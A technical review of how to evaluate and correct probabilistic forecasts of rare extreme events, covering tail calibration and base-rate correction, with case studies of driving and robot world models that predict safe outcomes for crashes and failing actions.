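A model that exaggerates danger can look better than an accurate one when both are scored only on crashes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all outcomes, the extremist forecast had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

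When a proper score is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ instead of the true density $g(y)$. Giving extreme cases extra weight in training therefore inflates their predicted probability, just as adding extra crashes to the training data does. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) includes a separate recalibration step for this reason.

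The dilemma also affects how to interpret evidence of underprediction. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that when evaluators select cases by their outcome, even a calibrated forecast seems to underpredict extremes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, when the outcome was 3, the best possible forecast had averaged only 1. Similarly, if a model correctly gives a 10% chance of a crash, 90% of its sampled futures will be safe even in the cases that end in a crash. Evaluators who test a model on crash footage therefore need some idea of how predictable each crash was. The problem is smaller when the outcome is nearly certain, for example when a car can no longer stop in time. In the simulations, it disappeared when the outcome was predictable enough.

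One remedy is to put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(x)\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

If $w(x)$ is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it, the score covers only forecasts about extremes, but it still counts every case, so false alarms worsen it. In the same simulation, the best forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist one 0.575. But a forecast that ignored all information about each case scored 0.019, so the weighted score barely separated it from the best one. If no outcome in the test exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the lighter tail always gets the better score, so the weighted score can favour underprediction in a small test.

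The other remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of outcome, and compare each forecast with how often a crash followed. The calibrated model gave 100 encounters a 10% chance of a crash, and 10 of them ended in one. The model that overpredicts gave 1,000 encounters a 90% chance, but only 10 of them (1%) ended in a crash.

### Tail calibration

Tail calibration applies this kind of check to extremes. Allen and colleagues split it into two conditions, one for how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ and one for how far they exceed it. For occurrence, the true frequency should match the average forecast probability:

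$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]}\to 1$$

For severity, they take the forecast distribution of the excess over the threshold, given that the outcome exceeds it:

$$F_t(x)=\frac{F(x+t)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

Putting each actual excess into this formula gives its rank within the forecast, from 0 to 1. If the severity forecasts are right, these ranks are evenly spread. The definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome, but in practice researchers check a few high thresholds.

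With $n$ forecasts, the occurrence ratio is the number of exceedances divided by the sum of their forecast probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the model underpredicts how often extremes occur, and too many ranks near 1 mean it underpredicts how severe they are. Allen and colleagues also combine the two checks in one curve, in which $z_i$ is the rank of case $i$:

$$\hat R_t(u)=\frac{\text{number of exceedances with } z_i\le u}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-F_i(t))}$$

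For a tail-calibrated forecast, the curve follows the diagonal $\hat R_t(u)=u$, and its value at $u=1$ is the occurrence ratio.

One test used 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. A statistical correction of the raw forecasts assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and standard checks would have suggested that its forecasts were reliable. But its tail was clearly too light above 10 and 15 mm. A version based on a distribution designed for extremes had a much better calibrated tail, yet the logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone choosing by average score would have picked the version that underpredicted heavy rain.

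Training on an average score doesn't always worsen predictions of extremes. For record heat, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports an occurrence ratio of about 0.97 for an AI model trained on CRPS, compared with 1.48 for a leading physics-based system.

A forecaster can pass the check overall and still be wrong in particular conditions, as with ordinary calibration. Allen and colleagues construct an "optimistic forecaster" that is tail calibrated across all cases together, but whose tail is too light once the conditions are known. To catch such errors, they sort the cases into groups and repeat the check in each. For a driving model, the groups could be dry, wet and icy roads.

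### Training for a calibrated tail

Developers can also put tail calibration into the training objective. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(F_i,y_i)+\gamma\int_0^1\left|\hat O_t\,\hat q_t(u)-u\right|du$$

The first term is the average score. In the second, $\hat O_t$ is the occurrence ratio and $\hat q_t(u)$ is the value below which a share $u$ of the severity ranks fall. When the tail is calibrated, $\hat O_t=1$ and $\hat q_t(u)=u$, so the penalty is zero. The parameter $\gamma$ controls the penalty's strength. Penalising severity errors alone made the forecasts much worse on every other measure.

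They tested the method on three-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded it. They compared the method with adding a threshold-weighted CRPS to the objective. The table shows the change at $\gamma=5$ relative to training on CRPS alone; positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
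|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Simple linear model | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

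The 187% increase in the linear model's overall calibration error is large partly because that error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the model's tail improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Even so, the weighted CRPS seems the better first choice, because it improved the tail by 45% to 49% in all three models with almost no loss of average accuracy. The direct penalty improved the tail slightly more in two models but hardly at all in the third.

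In the same experiment, Wessel and colleagues trained each type of neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks with a fixed type of distribution had nearly the same average CRPS, but some had reasonably calibrated tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. Choosing the network with the best CRPS would therefore be a poor way to find one with a well-calibrated tail.

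A trained model's forecasts can also be corrected without retraining. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) divides the possible outcomes into ranges, corrects the shape of the forecast within each range, and rescales each range's probability to match how often outcomes fall in it. The paper tests this on forecasts of German electricity prices, which were negative in 1.9% of hours. The calibration error for the size of negative prices fell from 0.061 to 0.005, while standard recalibration gave 0.064. The CRPS, an overall score where lower is better, worsened by about 2%, from 2.65 to 2.70.

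### How many extreme cases the checks need

Checking occurrence takes fewer extreme cases than checking severity. Suppose a model's probabilities add up to 10 expected crashes. If the probabilities are right and crashes are independent, the chance of seeing 16 or more is about 5%. If the true expected number is 20, the chance is 84%. A test with about 20 expected crashes will therefore usually reveal that a model has halved the risk. Estimating the occurrence ratio to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as in the calculation for road deaths. At 1 crash per 1,000 encounters, detecting the halved risk would take about 20,000 encounters, and estimating the ratio would take about 96,000.

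For severity, a standard test of whether $k$ ranks are evenly spread detects a departure only when the largest gap between the observed and expected shares exceeds roughly $1.36/\sqrt{k}$. This threshold is 14 percentage points with 100 extreme cases and 7 with 400. The rain study had roughly 800 cases above 10 mm and 400 above 15 mm. The wind study had at most about 2,000 training cases above its wind threshold, and too little data to use a higher threshold.

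These numbers are for independent cases, but neighbouring stations often record the same storm, and many clips can come from one crash. Checking dry, wet and icy roads separately requires enough extreme cases in each group. A collection of 100 crash clips may be large enough for a rough check of severity, but calculating an occurrence ratio also requires forecasts for safe encounters, either at their natural frequency or with weights that restore it.

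## Controlled tests: driving models that imagine safe endings

Few developers can collect thousands of ordinary encounters for each crash, so researchers often start from past crashes and check whether a model predicts them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, published by a University of Wisconsin–Madison team in November 2026, used 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera crashed. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Each model received one camera frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced a video recorded whether it showed a collision.

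Vista, a driving model from 2024, and GEM, from 2025, predicted few of the crashes from any starting point. Low recall two seconds before a crash is weak evidence of bias, because even a calibrated model should predict some safe endings while the driver can still react. That explanation mostly fails half a second before a crash, because full braking in that time slows a car by only about 14 km/h.

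| Model | Crashes predicted 0.5 s ahead (100 scenes) | 95% confidence interval | False collisions, accident collection (50 clips) | False collisions, routine driving (100 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 5–16% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 7–20% | 2% | 1% or less |
| Corrected model | 86% | 78–91% | 8% | 1% or less |

### How the crashes disappeared

The team sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second test by why no crash occurred. Most often, Vista and GEM did not follow the path they had been given, for example by slowing or stopping the camera car before the conflict. In another common pattern, the other vehicle moved at the same speed as the camera car, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In other videos, another road user changed speed or direction, or faded out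 of view. In one recording, a van crosses the camera car's path and the two collide. In Vista's version the van vanishes, and in GEM's the camera car stops.

When a model departs from the given path, it predicts the result of a different action, so it can be wrong even if it predicts the traffic correctly. A planner would then judge a reckless path by the outcome of a cautious one.

Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. The models saw only a single frame, which *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) notes does not show how fast surrounding traffic is moving. They were also given a path from the recording of the crash, as four points about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds into the clip. In the half-second test, all four points fall after the impact, so a sudden stop in the path could reveal the crash to a model trained on accident videos. All three models had the same inputs, but only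 the corrected one had learned from this collection how such frames and paths usually continue.

### Training on accident video

The team built its corrected model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose model that turns a still image into a video. The training data combined 7,700 clips of routine city driving from nuScenes with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed crashes and 1,745 showed ordinary driving from earlier in the same videos. The team repeated clips of turns five times to offset the large amount of straight driving, after which crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

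The team first retrained the video generator on this mixture. They then froze it and trained an added network that takes the planned path and, optionally, boxes showing where other road users will be in each frame. During this second stage, they often removed the boxes from a random frame onward, so the model also learned to predict without them, as it had to in the crash test.

The second stage also changed the training objective. The usual objective counts errors equally across the image, so road, buildings and sky dominate it, although a crash may depend on one small patch. The new objective gives more weight to the areas inside the boxes:

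$$\mathcal L=E\left[\lambda(s)\sum_{t,c,i,j}\left(1+q_t\,\bar A_{t,c,i,j}\right)\left(\hat z_{t,c,i,j}-z_{t,c,i,j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the real video and $\hat z$ is the model's estimate of it from a noisy copy. The sum runs over frames $t$, channels $c$ and image positions $i,j$, and $\lambda(s)$ adjusts for the amount of noise $s$. The term $\bar A$ is largest where the boxes are, and $q_t$ is 1 in frames with boxes and 0 otherwise. Every position has a weight of at least 1, so the model is still trained to reproduce the background.

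Taken literally, the formula adds little extra weight. The team scales $\bar A$ so that its squares add up to 1 over a clip's 64,000 positions in each channel. If the boxes evenly fill a tenth of those positions, $\bar A$ is $1/\sqrt{6{,}400}$, or 0.0125, inside them, which adds about 1% to the weight. If they evenly fill a hundredth, it adds about 4%.

To test the new objective, the team trained a version without it. They gave both versions boxes for movements invented by a scenario generator called STRIVE, and measured how closely the road users in the video followed the boxes. The full model did better, especially with pedestrians, as the larger weight for small boxes would suggest. But this tested only whether the model follows instructions about other road users. The team did not report how many crashes the version without the new objective predicted, and did not train a version without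 accident videos. The 86% is therefore a result of the whole method, including training footage from the same collection as the test. The accident videos are the most likely main cause, but the study does not isolate their effect.

### False collisions and missing near misses

On collision-free clips from the accident collection, the corrected model generated a collision in 4 of 50 cases (8%), compared with 1 of 50 (2%) each for Vista and GEM. Chance could easily explain this difference. The corrected model matched or beat both on standard measures of video quality, so the accident videos did not noticeably worsen its routine predictions.

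However, the safe clips from the accident collection all came from before any conflict began, and none was chosen as a near miss. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle came dangerously close could do well on both halves of the test. A single frame is also least informative in near misses, since a car that will stop in time can look just like one that won't. The false alarm rate in near misses, which matters most to a planner, is still unknown.

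The study also lacks a simple baseline. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) includes one in a test of a different driving model on 250 episodes of replayed real traffic. The learned model detected 93% of dangerous actions, with false alarms for 10% of safe ones. The baseline, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, detected about as many, but with false alarms for 17%. At a 10% false alarm rate, it would still have detected 85%. Learning therefore helped, but most of the dangerous actions could be detected without it. The baseline might also predict many of the 100 dashcam crashes if it had a few earlier frames from which to estimate speeds.

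### Choosing between two paths

The Wisconsin team next tested whether better crash prediction led to better choices. They picked 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving-software benchmark built on recorded scenes. In each scene, two driving programs had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. A video model predicted the result of each path, and a scoring program chose between them by detecting road users in the predicted video and estimating their distance from the car.

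Choices based on Vista's videos scored an average of 0.637, and those based on the corrected model's videos scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Given the limits on the two paths' scores, the corrected model led to the better choice in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team chose these scenes because exactly one path succeeded, so the gain would be much smaller in ordinary driving, where both programs usually propose acceptable paths.

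The last test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials in Wisconsin, in dry and snowy conditions, a human drove the van at low speed while the team pulled the dummy across its path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. Afterwards, the team picked five moments before each crossing and five during the driver's response, and had the models choose between continuing and braking. The driver's action counted as correct.

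| Model | Correct before the crossing (continue) | Correct during the response (brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Corrected model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In all three of its mistakes, the corrected model chose braking slightly early, at the last moment before the dummy began to cross. In one example from the response stage, the scoring program gave braking 0.98 and continuing 0.06 on the corrected model's videos. On Vista's videos it gave 0.59 and 0.75, because the dummy stayed at a constant distance while the van drove on. These trials avoid the problem of a path that reveals the crash, and the corrected model had no training data from the van. But the 60 moments come from only six crossings, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be. Neither model controlled the van, and the corrected model needed about 23 seconds to generate each four-second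 video, which is far too slow for use on the road.

### Simulated misbehaviour

Researchers can generate dangerous driving in a simulator instead of waiting for accidents. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on about 4 million clips of online driving videos, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from the driving simulator CARLA. In roughly half of the CARLA clips, a competent program drove for one second, then a program that drove badly took over for four. The second program veered to one side, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead. The clips with bad driving made up about 1% of the collection.

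For the simulated clips, the researchers always gave the model the car's path during training. They reasoned that the earlier frames would not explain why the car suddenly swerved, and that unexplained swerves could spoil what the model learned about normal driving. Supplying the path links the danger to the action that causes it, so the model should be less likely to predict danger everywhere.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of ReSim without the simulated clips, which isolates the clips' effect. One test used 540 samples of ordinary driving from a Waymo dataset that the model had not seen. A separate program estimated the car's path from each generated video and compared it with the requested path. The average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated data and 0.86 with it. Real videos scored 0.58 because the program's estimates are imperfect, so the simulated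 clips removed about half of the error above that level. For paths that a careful driver would not take, 15 people compared videos from the three models, and the full version of ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path.

ReSim also tested choices between paths in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two driving programs failed, and graded those choices with a benchmark score out of 100. A second learned model scored ReSim's videos, while choices made with Vista relied on Vista's own reward, based on how uncertain its predictions are.

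| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always use one program | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Average the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated data | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulated data | 74.1 |
| Always choose the better path | 94.2 |

The simulated clips added 4.4 points, less than a third of ReSim's lead over Vista, and some of that lead may come from the different scoring method. This gain may understate the clips' value, because both versions of ReSim used a scoring model trained on simulated driving. The study did not measure recall or false alarms on real crashes, so it cannot show whether ReSim would predict more of the dashcam crashes than Vista did. ReSim's failures include a video in which the car passes through a parapet.

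In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead altered real driving recordings from nuScenes. They rerouted the camera car so that it hit a vehicle or barrier or left the road, then recalculated the surroundings from its new position. Their model predicts which parts of the space around the car will be occupied. Models trained only on safe driving often removed the obstacle or turned grass into road in their predictions, which the researchers call "optimistic bias".

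They also measured how such a model harms training. A driving policy scored 88.1 on NAVSIM before further training. Training it on an uncorrected model's predictions lowered the score to 85.3, while training it on predictions from a model whose data included invented failures raised it to 89.1. Other changes brought it to 89.8. Among these studies, the difference between 85.3 and 89.1 is the clearest evidence that failure data, rather than some other improvement, makes a model more useful for driving. The collision rate fell only slightly, from 1.8% for the original policy to 1.6% for the final one, according to the supplement to the published version, *AD-R1* (2026).

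### Real accidents compared with invented ones

The three sources of danger have different weaknesses.

| | Accident video | Simulated misbehaviour | Failures placed in real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | Yang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
| Share of training data | 41% of samples | About 1% of clips | 20% of samples |
| Car's path | Estimated from the video | Known exactly | Known exactly |
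| Cause of the danger | Any road user | Mainly the car itself | The car itself |
| Appearance and motion | Real | Simulated | Real scene, simplified collision |

Accident video includes mistakes by other drivers that a simulator's designers may not have thought of. But it records only one ending per scene, so it can't show what would have happened if the driver had braked. A simulator can run the same scene with and without braking, which is the comparison a planner needs. It would be sensible to use real accidents for the behaviour of other road users and simulated ones for the effects of the car's own actions, though none of these studies tested that combination.

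Training on crashes does not guarantee realistic impacts. In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight video models the first frame and a written description of a crash, then measured how far the generated vehicles violated conservation of momentum. Lower scores are better. The reference crashes scored 0.31, while the models scored between 0.68 and 0.96, with Google's Veo 3.1 at 0.77. Further training on simulated and real crashes improved one model from 0.89 to 0.65. Videos with no contact automatically scored 1, so a poor score can reflect missing collisions as well as physically impossible ones. Even so, a model that correctly predicts a crash may predict its severity poorly.

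### Correcting for the extra crashes

Adding crashes to the training data raises the crash rate that the model learns. If real crashes occur in 1 clip in 10,000, a model trained on clips that are 41% crashes sees them about 4,000 times too often. At that real rate, a model that caught 86% of crashes and wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of safe clips would produce about 930 false collisions for every crash it correctly predicted.

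Written in terms of odds, King and Zeng's adjustment for logistic regression applies to any model that outputs a probability:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p'}{1-p'}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

Here $p'$ is the model's output, $p$ is the corrected probability, $\pi'$ is the share of crashes in the training data, and $\pi$ is their true share. If half of the training cases are crashes and the true share is 1 in 10,000, the correction turns an output of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) into odds of 1 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.0001.

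*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) credits a 2001 paper by Elkan with formally deriving an equivalent adjustment. Forecasters have used this kind of correction with neural networks. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a model trained on every heatwave in the training data but only a tenth of the ordinary cases. This makes the model's predicted odds of a heatwave ten times too high, so an output of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 9%.

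The correction assumes that enrichment changed only how often crashes appear, so both the crashes and the safe cases in the training data must look like those on the road. It can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the correction to models trained on artificial rare cases, made by interpolating between real ones, and their calibration did not improve. Accident videos from other cameras and places also break the assumption, and simulated crashes probably break it more.

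The training data must include near misses, because no adjustment to the model's output can replace them. Suppose that there are 100 near misses on the road for every crash, and that the two look identical in a single frame. The true risk in such a frame is about 1%. If the training data contain the crashes but none of the near misses, a model that fits them perfectly outputs 100%. The odds are then infinite, and dividing them by 10,000 leaves them infinite.

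Neither the Wisconsin team nor Yang and colleagues applied a base-rate correction. Their models generate videos rather than crash probabilities, and the Wisconsin team drew only one video per input. Yan and colleagues instead limited invented failures to 20% of the samples, partly to keep the model from expecting too much danger. In their supplement, raising the share to 50% barely improved the prediction of failures and lowered the driving score from 89.8 to 87.4.

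A developer could estimate a path's crash probability by generating many videos of it. If 40 out of 50 showed a crash, the raw estimate would be 80%. With crashes making up 41% of the training data and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected risk would be about 0.06%, provided the assumption held. Those 50 videos would take 19 minutes to generate at the Wisconsin model's speed. The correction changes how much progress is worth giving up to avoid the risk, but not which of two paths looks riskier. The Wisconsin team's scoring rule doesn't make this correction, and it cuts a path's score by at least half if the path's one generated video shows a near contact.

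## Controlled tests: robot models that predict success for failing actions

Robot arms allow a cleaner test than dashcam footage, where a crash recording shows only one outcome. Researchers can take a recording of a robot completing a task, alter its actions so that it fails, and check whether a model predicts the failure. Both versions start from the same scene, so the test isolates the effect of the actions. For example, if a robot is carrying an apple to a crate and its gripper opens on the way, the apple should fall, but a model may still show it arriving in the crate. Predicting success for failing actions is called optimism bias.

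Task failure is a useful stand-in for danger because robots fail often enough to fill a test set and the outcome is easy to see. People who record demonstrations also mostly keep the successful ones, so failures are missing from the data much as crashes are missing from driving data. But failures make up roughly 30% to 60% of the cases in most of these tests, so a good result does not show that a model can predict an event that happens once in 10,000 attempts. A robot can also fail safely, for example by dropping an apple or stopping short, or complete its task but injure someone on the way.

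### Optimism in current models

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations with six kinds of altered action, in which the robot grips with half the usual force, lets go in mid-air, opens its hand too early, tilts its wrist, shakes its arms or overshoots the object. Half of the configurations took joint commands as input. The other half took text, so the researchers described each failure in words, for example a robot lifting an apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force".

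An automated judge, a large model that reads images and text, compared late frames from the normal and altered predictions. If the object was in the same general place or condition in both predictions for at least four of seven frames, the judge recorded optimism. To check this and the benchmark's other automated judges, people made 16,704 labelling decisions on 906 generated videos. The optimism judge agreed with the human labels on 87.8% of 294 clips.

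Optimism ranged from 51% to 87% in the models that took joint commands and from 13% to 69% in those that took text. The text models had an advantage because some descriptions stated that the robot let go too soon. Wan 2.1 had the lowest optimism, which may be partly due to the poor quality of its videos. In a pilot study, people found only 6.9% of them physically plausible, and incoherent videos contain few recognisable successes.

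Further training on mostly successful demonstrations improved ordinary predictions but did not correct the optimism. In the smaller version of the DreamDojo model, the share of ordinary tasks completed in the predicted videos rose from 14% to 92%, but optimism also rose, from 51% to 77%. In the larger version, completion rose from 18% to 92% and optimism stayed at 87%.

These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 altered actions per model and a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points either way. The judge compared the model's prediction for each altered action with its prediction for the normal action, and did not check whether either reached the goal. Before further training, the larger DreamDojo completed few ordinary tasks, so in many of the cases counted as "optimistic", both predictions may show the same failure.

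A more basic problem is that Yang and colleagues assumed the altered actions would fail and did not execute them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed actions altered in the same six ways. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. On a real arm, weak grips, early releases and slips failed in all 30 attempts at full severity, but tilting the wrist succeeded in all 10. The robots and the sizes of the changes differed from MiraBench's, so these figures do not show how many of MiraBench's actions would have succeeded. But some of the optimism MiraBench measured may have been correct prediction.

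### Repairing a model with executed failures

Xu and colleagues use their executed sequences to correct existing models, with a method they call CureWM. They start from a successful demonstration, leave the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, and alter the later actions at several levels of severity. They run each altered sequence and record whether it succeeds. They then fine-tune the model on the failures, the successes, and its original data, without changing its structure or training objective.

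Most of the tests used Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions, predicts the resulting images and gives the outcome a value, which should be high if the task will succeed. A value above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. Optimism is the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5, so recall is 100% minus optimism. The false alarm rate is the share of successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less.

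They also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the 0.5 threshold. If $V^+$ is the value of a randomly chosen successful action and $V^-$ that of a randomly chosen failing one, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(V^+>V^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(V^+=V^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success has a higher value than every failure.

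The original training data had 2,000 records, 300 of them failures. CureWM added 242 altered sequences that failed and 580 that succeeded, all from LIBERO-Goal. The table compares the resulting model with one fine-tuned for equally long on the original data alone. CureWM added no altered sequences from the task sets in the other three rows.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
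| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the unrepaired model predicted failure for 20% of failing actions and 31% of successful ones, so the actions it flagged were more likely to succeed than the ones it didn't. After the repair, it correctly predicted 70% of failures. The 30% optimism figure is the best of four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. The test actions came from demonstrations that CureWM had not altered for training, but most of those demonstrations were in the original data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations new to the model. On those, optimism fell from 28% to 11%.

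The repair helped with some kinds of failure much more than others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking arms. It rose from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 35% to 68%. Tilted wrists account for about 70% of the additional false alarms on LIBERO-Goal.

If only 1 action in 100 failed, a false alarm rate of 38% would mean that fewer than 2% of the repaired model's warnings were correct. The model could then help choose between actions, but it would be unreliable as an alarm.

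### Why failures need successful partners

The model was highly optimistic even though its original data contained 300 failures. Repeating those failures more often in training lowered optimism only to 78%. A likely reason is that when each situation appears with only one action, a model can fit every outcome from the situation alone, so it learns little from failures about the effects of actions.

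Pairs remove that shortcut. Suppose one action from a situation succeeds and another fails. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, $p$, so its total log score for the pair is

$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)\ge 2\ln 2\approx 1.39$$

A model that ignores the action can do no better than predict $p=0.5$ for both the successful and the failing action, which gives a total log loss of 1.39. A model that gives the successful action a 90% chance of success and the failing one 10% has a loss of 0.21. Training therefore rewards the model for using the action, but it does not guarantee that the model will learn the right relationship between actions and outcomes or apply it to new tasks.

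To test whether the source of failures matters, Xu and colleagues let a robot policy run 8,000 times in the simulator and collected 238 new failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with each task contributing as many failures to one set as to the other. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful altered sequences, for the same number of steps.

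| Failures added | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Value gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79% |
| 140 fresh failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 67% |
| 140 altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 47% |

The value gap is the difference between the two averages. Fresh failures lowered the values of successful and failing actions almost equally, while altered demonstrations lowered mainly those of failing actions. About half the fresh failures had a successful run from the same starting point, but the two runs differed from the first action onward, which makes it harder to tell which difference mattered.

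This comparison probably overstates the advantage of pairing. The test failures came from the same kinds of alteration as the paired model's training failures. The model trained on fresh failures also had 580 altered sequences in its training data, all of them successful, which could have taught it that such alterations are harmless. A fairer test would also include fresh policy failures. Xu and colleagues say that failure type and timing differed, so the shared beginnings may not be the only cause of the advantage.

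Their other experiments give moderate support for including successful partners. Without the 580 successful sequences, optimism was 43% to 49% in two training runs. With successful sequences from different demonstrations, it was 45% to 60%. The full method's range was lower, at 30% to 43%, but its highest result was close to the lowest results of the other two.

### When lower optimism is only pessimism

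A model can score well on optimism by predicting failure for everything. On LIBERO-10, optimism was 2.5% even before the repair, but the false alarm rate was 99%. The AUROC was about 0.49, so the model could not tell successes from failures.

Discounting during training may partly explain this. Training multiplies the value of a success by 0.99 for every step that remains, so a success 69 or more steps away has a target value below 0.5. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 can count a distant success as a failure.

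Training can also cause pessimism directly. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, lower than CureWM's 17%, but the average value of successful actions in that test dropped to 0.147. On new failures, the mislabelled model's optimism was 58%, almost twice CureWM's, so choosing a model only by its optimism on the training failures would have meant choosing the worse one.

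Some pessimism may be acceptable when a planner deliberately avoids uncertain actions, but it does not help the planner tell which actions are safe. The same concern applies to driving models trained on extra crashes, which may become more pessimistic without getting better at distinguishing safe actions from dangerous ones.

Better discrimination between successful and failing actions did not reliably improve control either. In a simulated kitchen, training on altered grasping actions for 5,000 steps made Cosmos Policy's predicted values more sensitive to its actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network chooses the actions, so it may have partly learned to copy the failures. Longer training raised the number of successes to 26. Using the predicted values to pick the best of several actions gave no statistically clear benefit.

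### How much of the optimism lies in the judge

The repair also worked on a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down. Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which predicts video without giving a value, and counted a prediction as optimistic if a numerical measure of image similarity showed it was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two rounds of tests, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failing actions, compared with 10 of 30 after the CureWM repair. A repair trained on the cup did not carry over to picking up a cube.

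Three people then watched predictions from the first round without knowing which model had made them. In the unrepaired model's videos, they judged 8 of 15 failing actions to have succeeded, compared with 13 by the similarity measure. In the repaired model's videos, they judged that none had, compared with 6 by the measure. The repair reduced optimism by both counts. The viewers also judged all 5 successful actions correctly in the repaired model's videos, up from 3 of 5 in the unrepaired model's, so this small sample showed no sign of general pessimism.

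Automated judges can also undercount optimistic predictions. MiraBench's judge detected only a third of those that people had identified in videos from Happy Horse, a commercial model, so Happy Horse's optimism score of 44% is probably too low. Comparing optimism between models requires checking the judge on each one, because its error rates can differ between models by more than their actual optimism does.

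### From single actions to success rates

Developers often want to know a policy's success rate, which requires correct predictions over many runs. *DreamTrue* tests this with 240 simulated runs of four robot policies, 96 of which succeeded. People watched the predicted videos without knowing which model had produced them and decided whether the robot had completed its task in each.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
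|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes predicted as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
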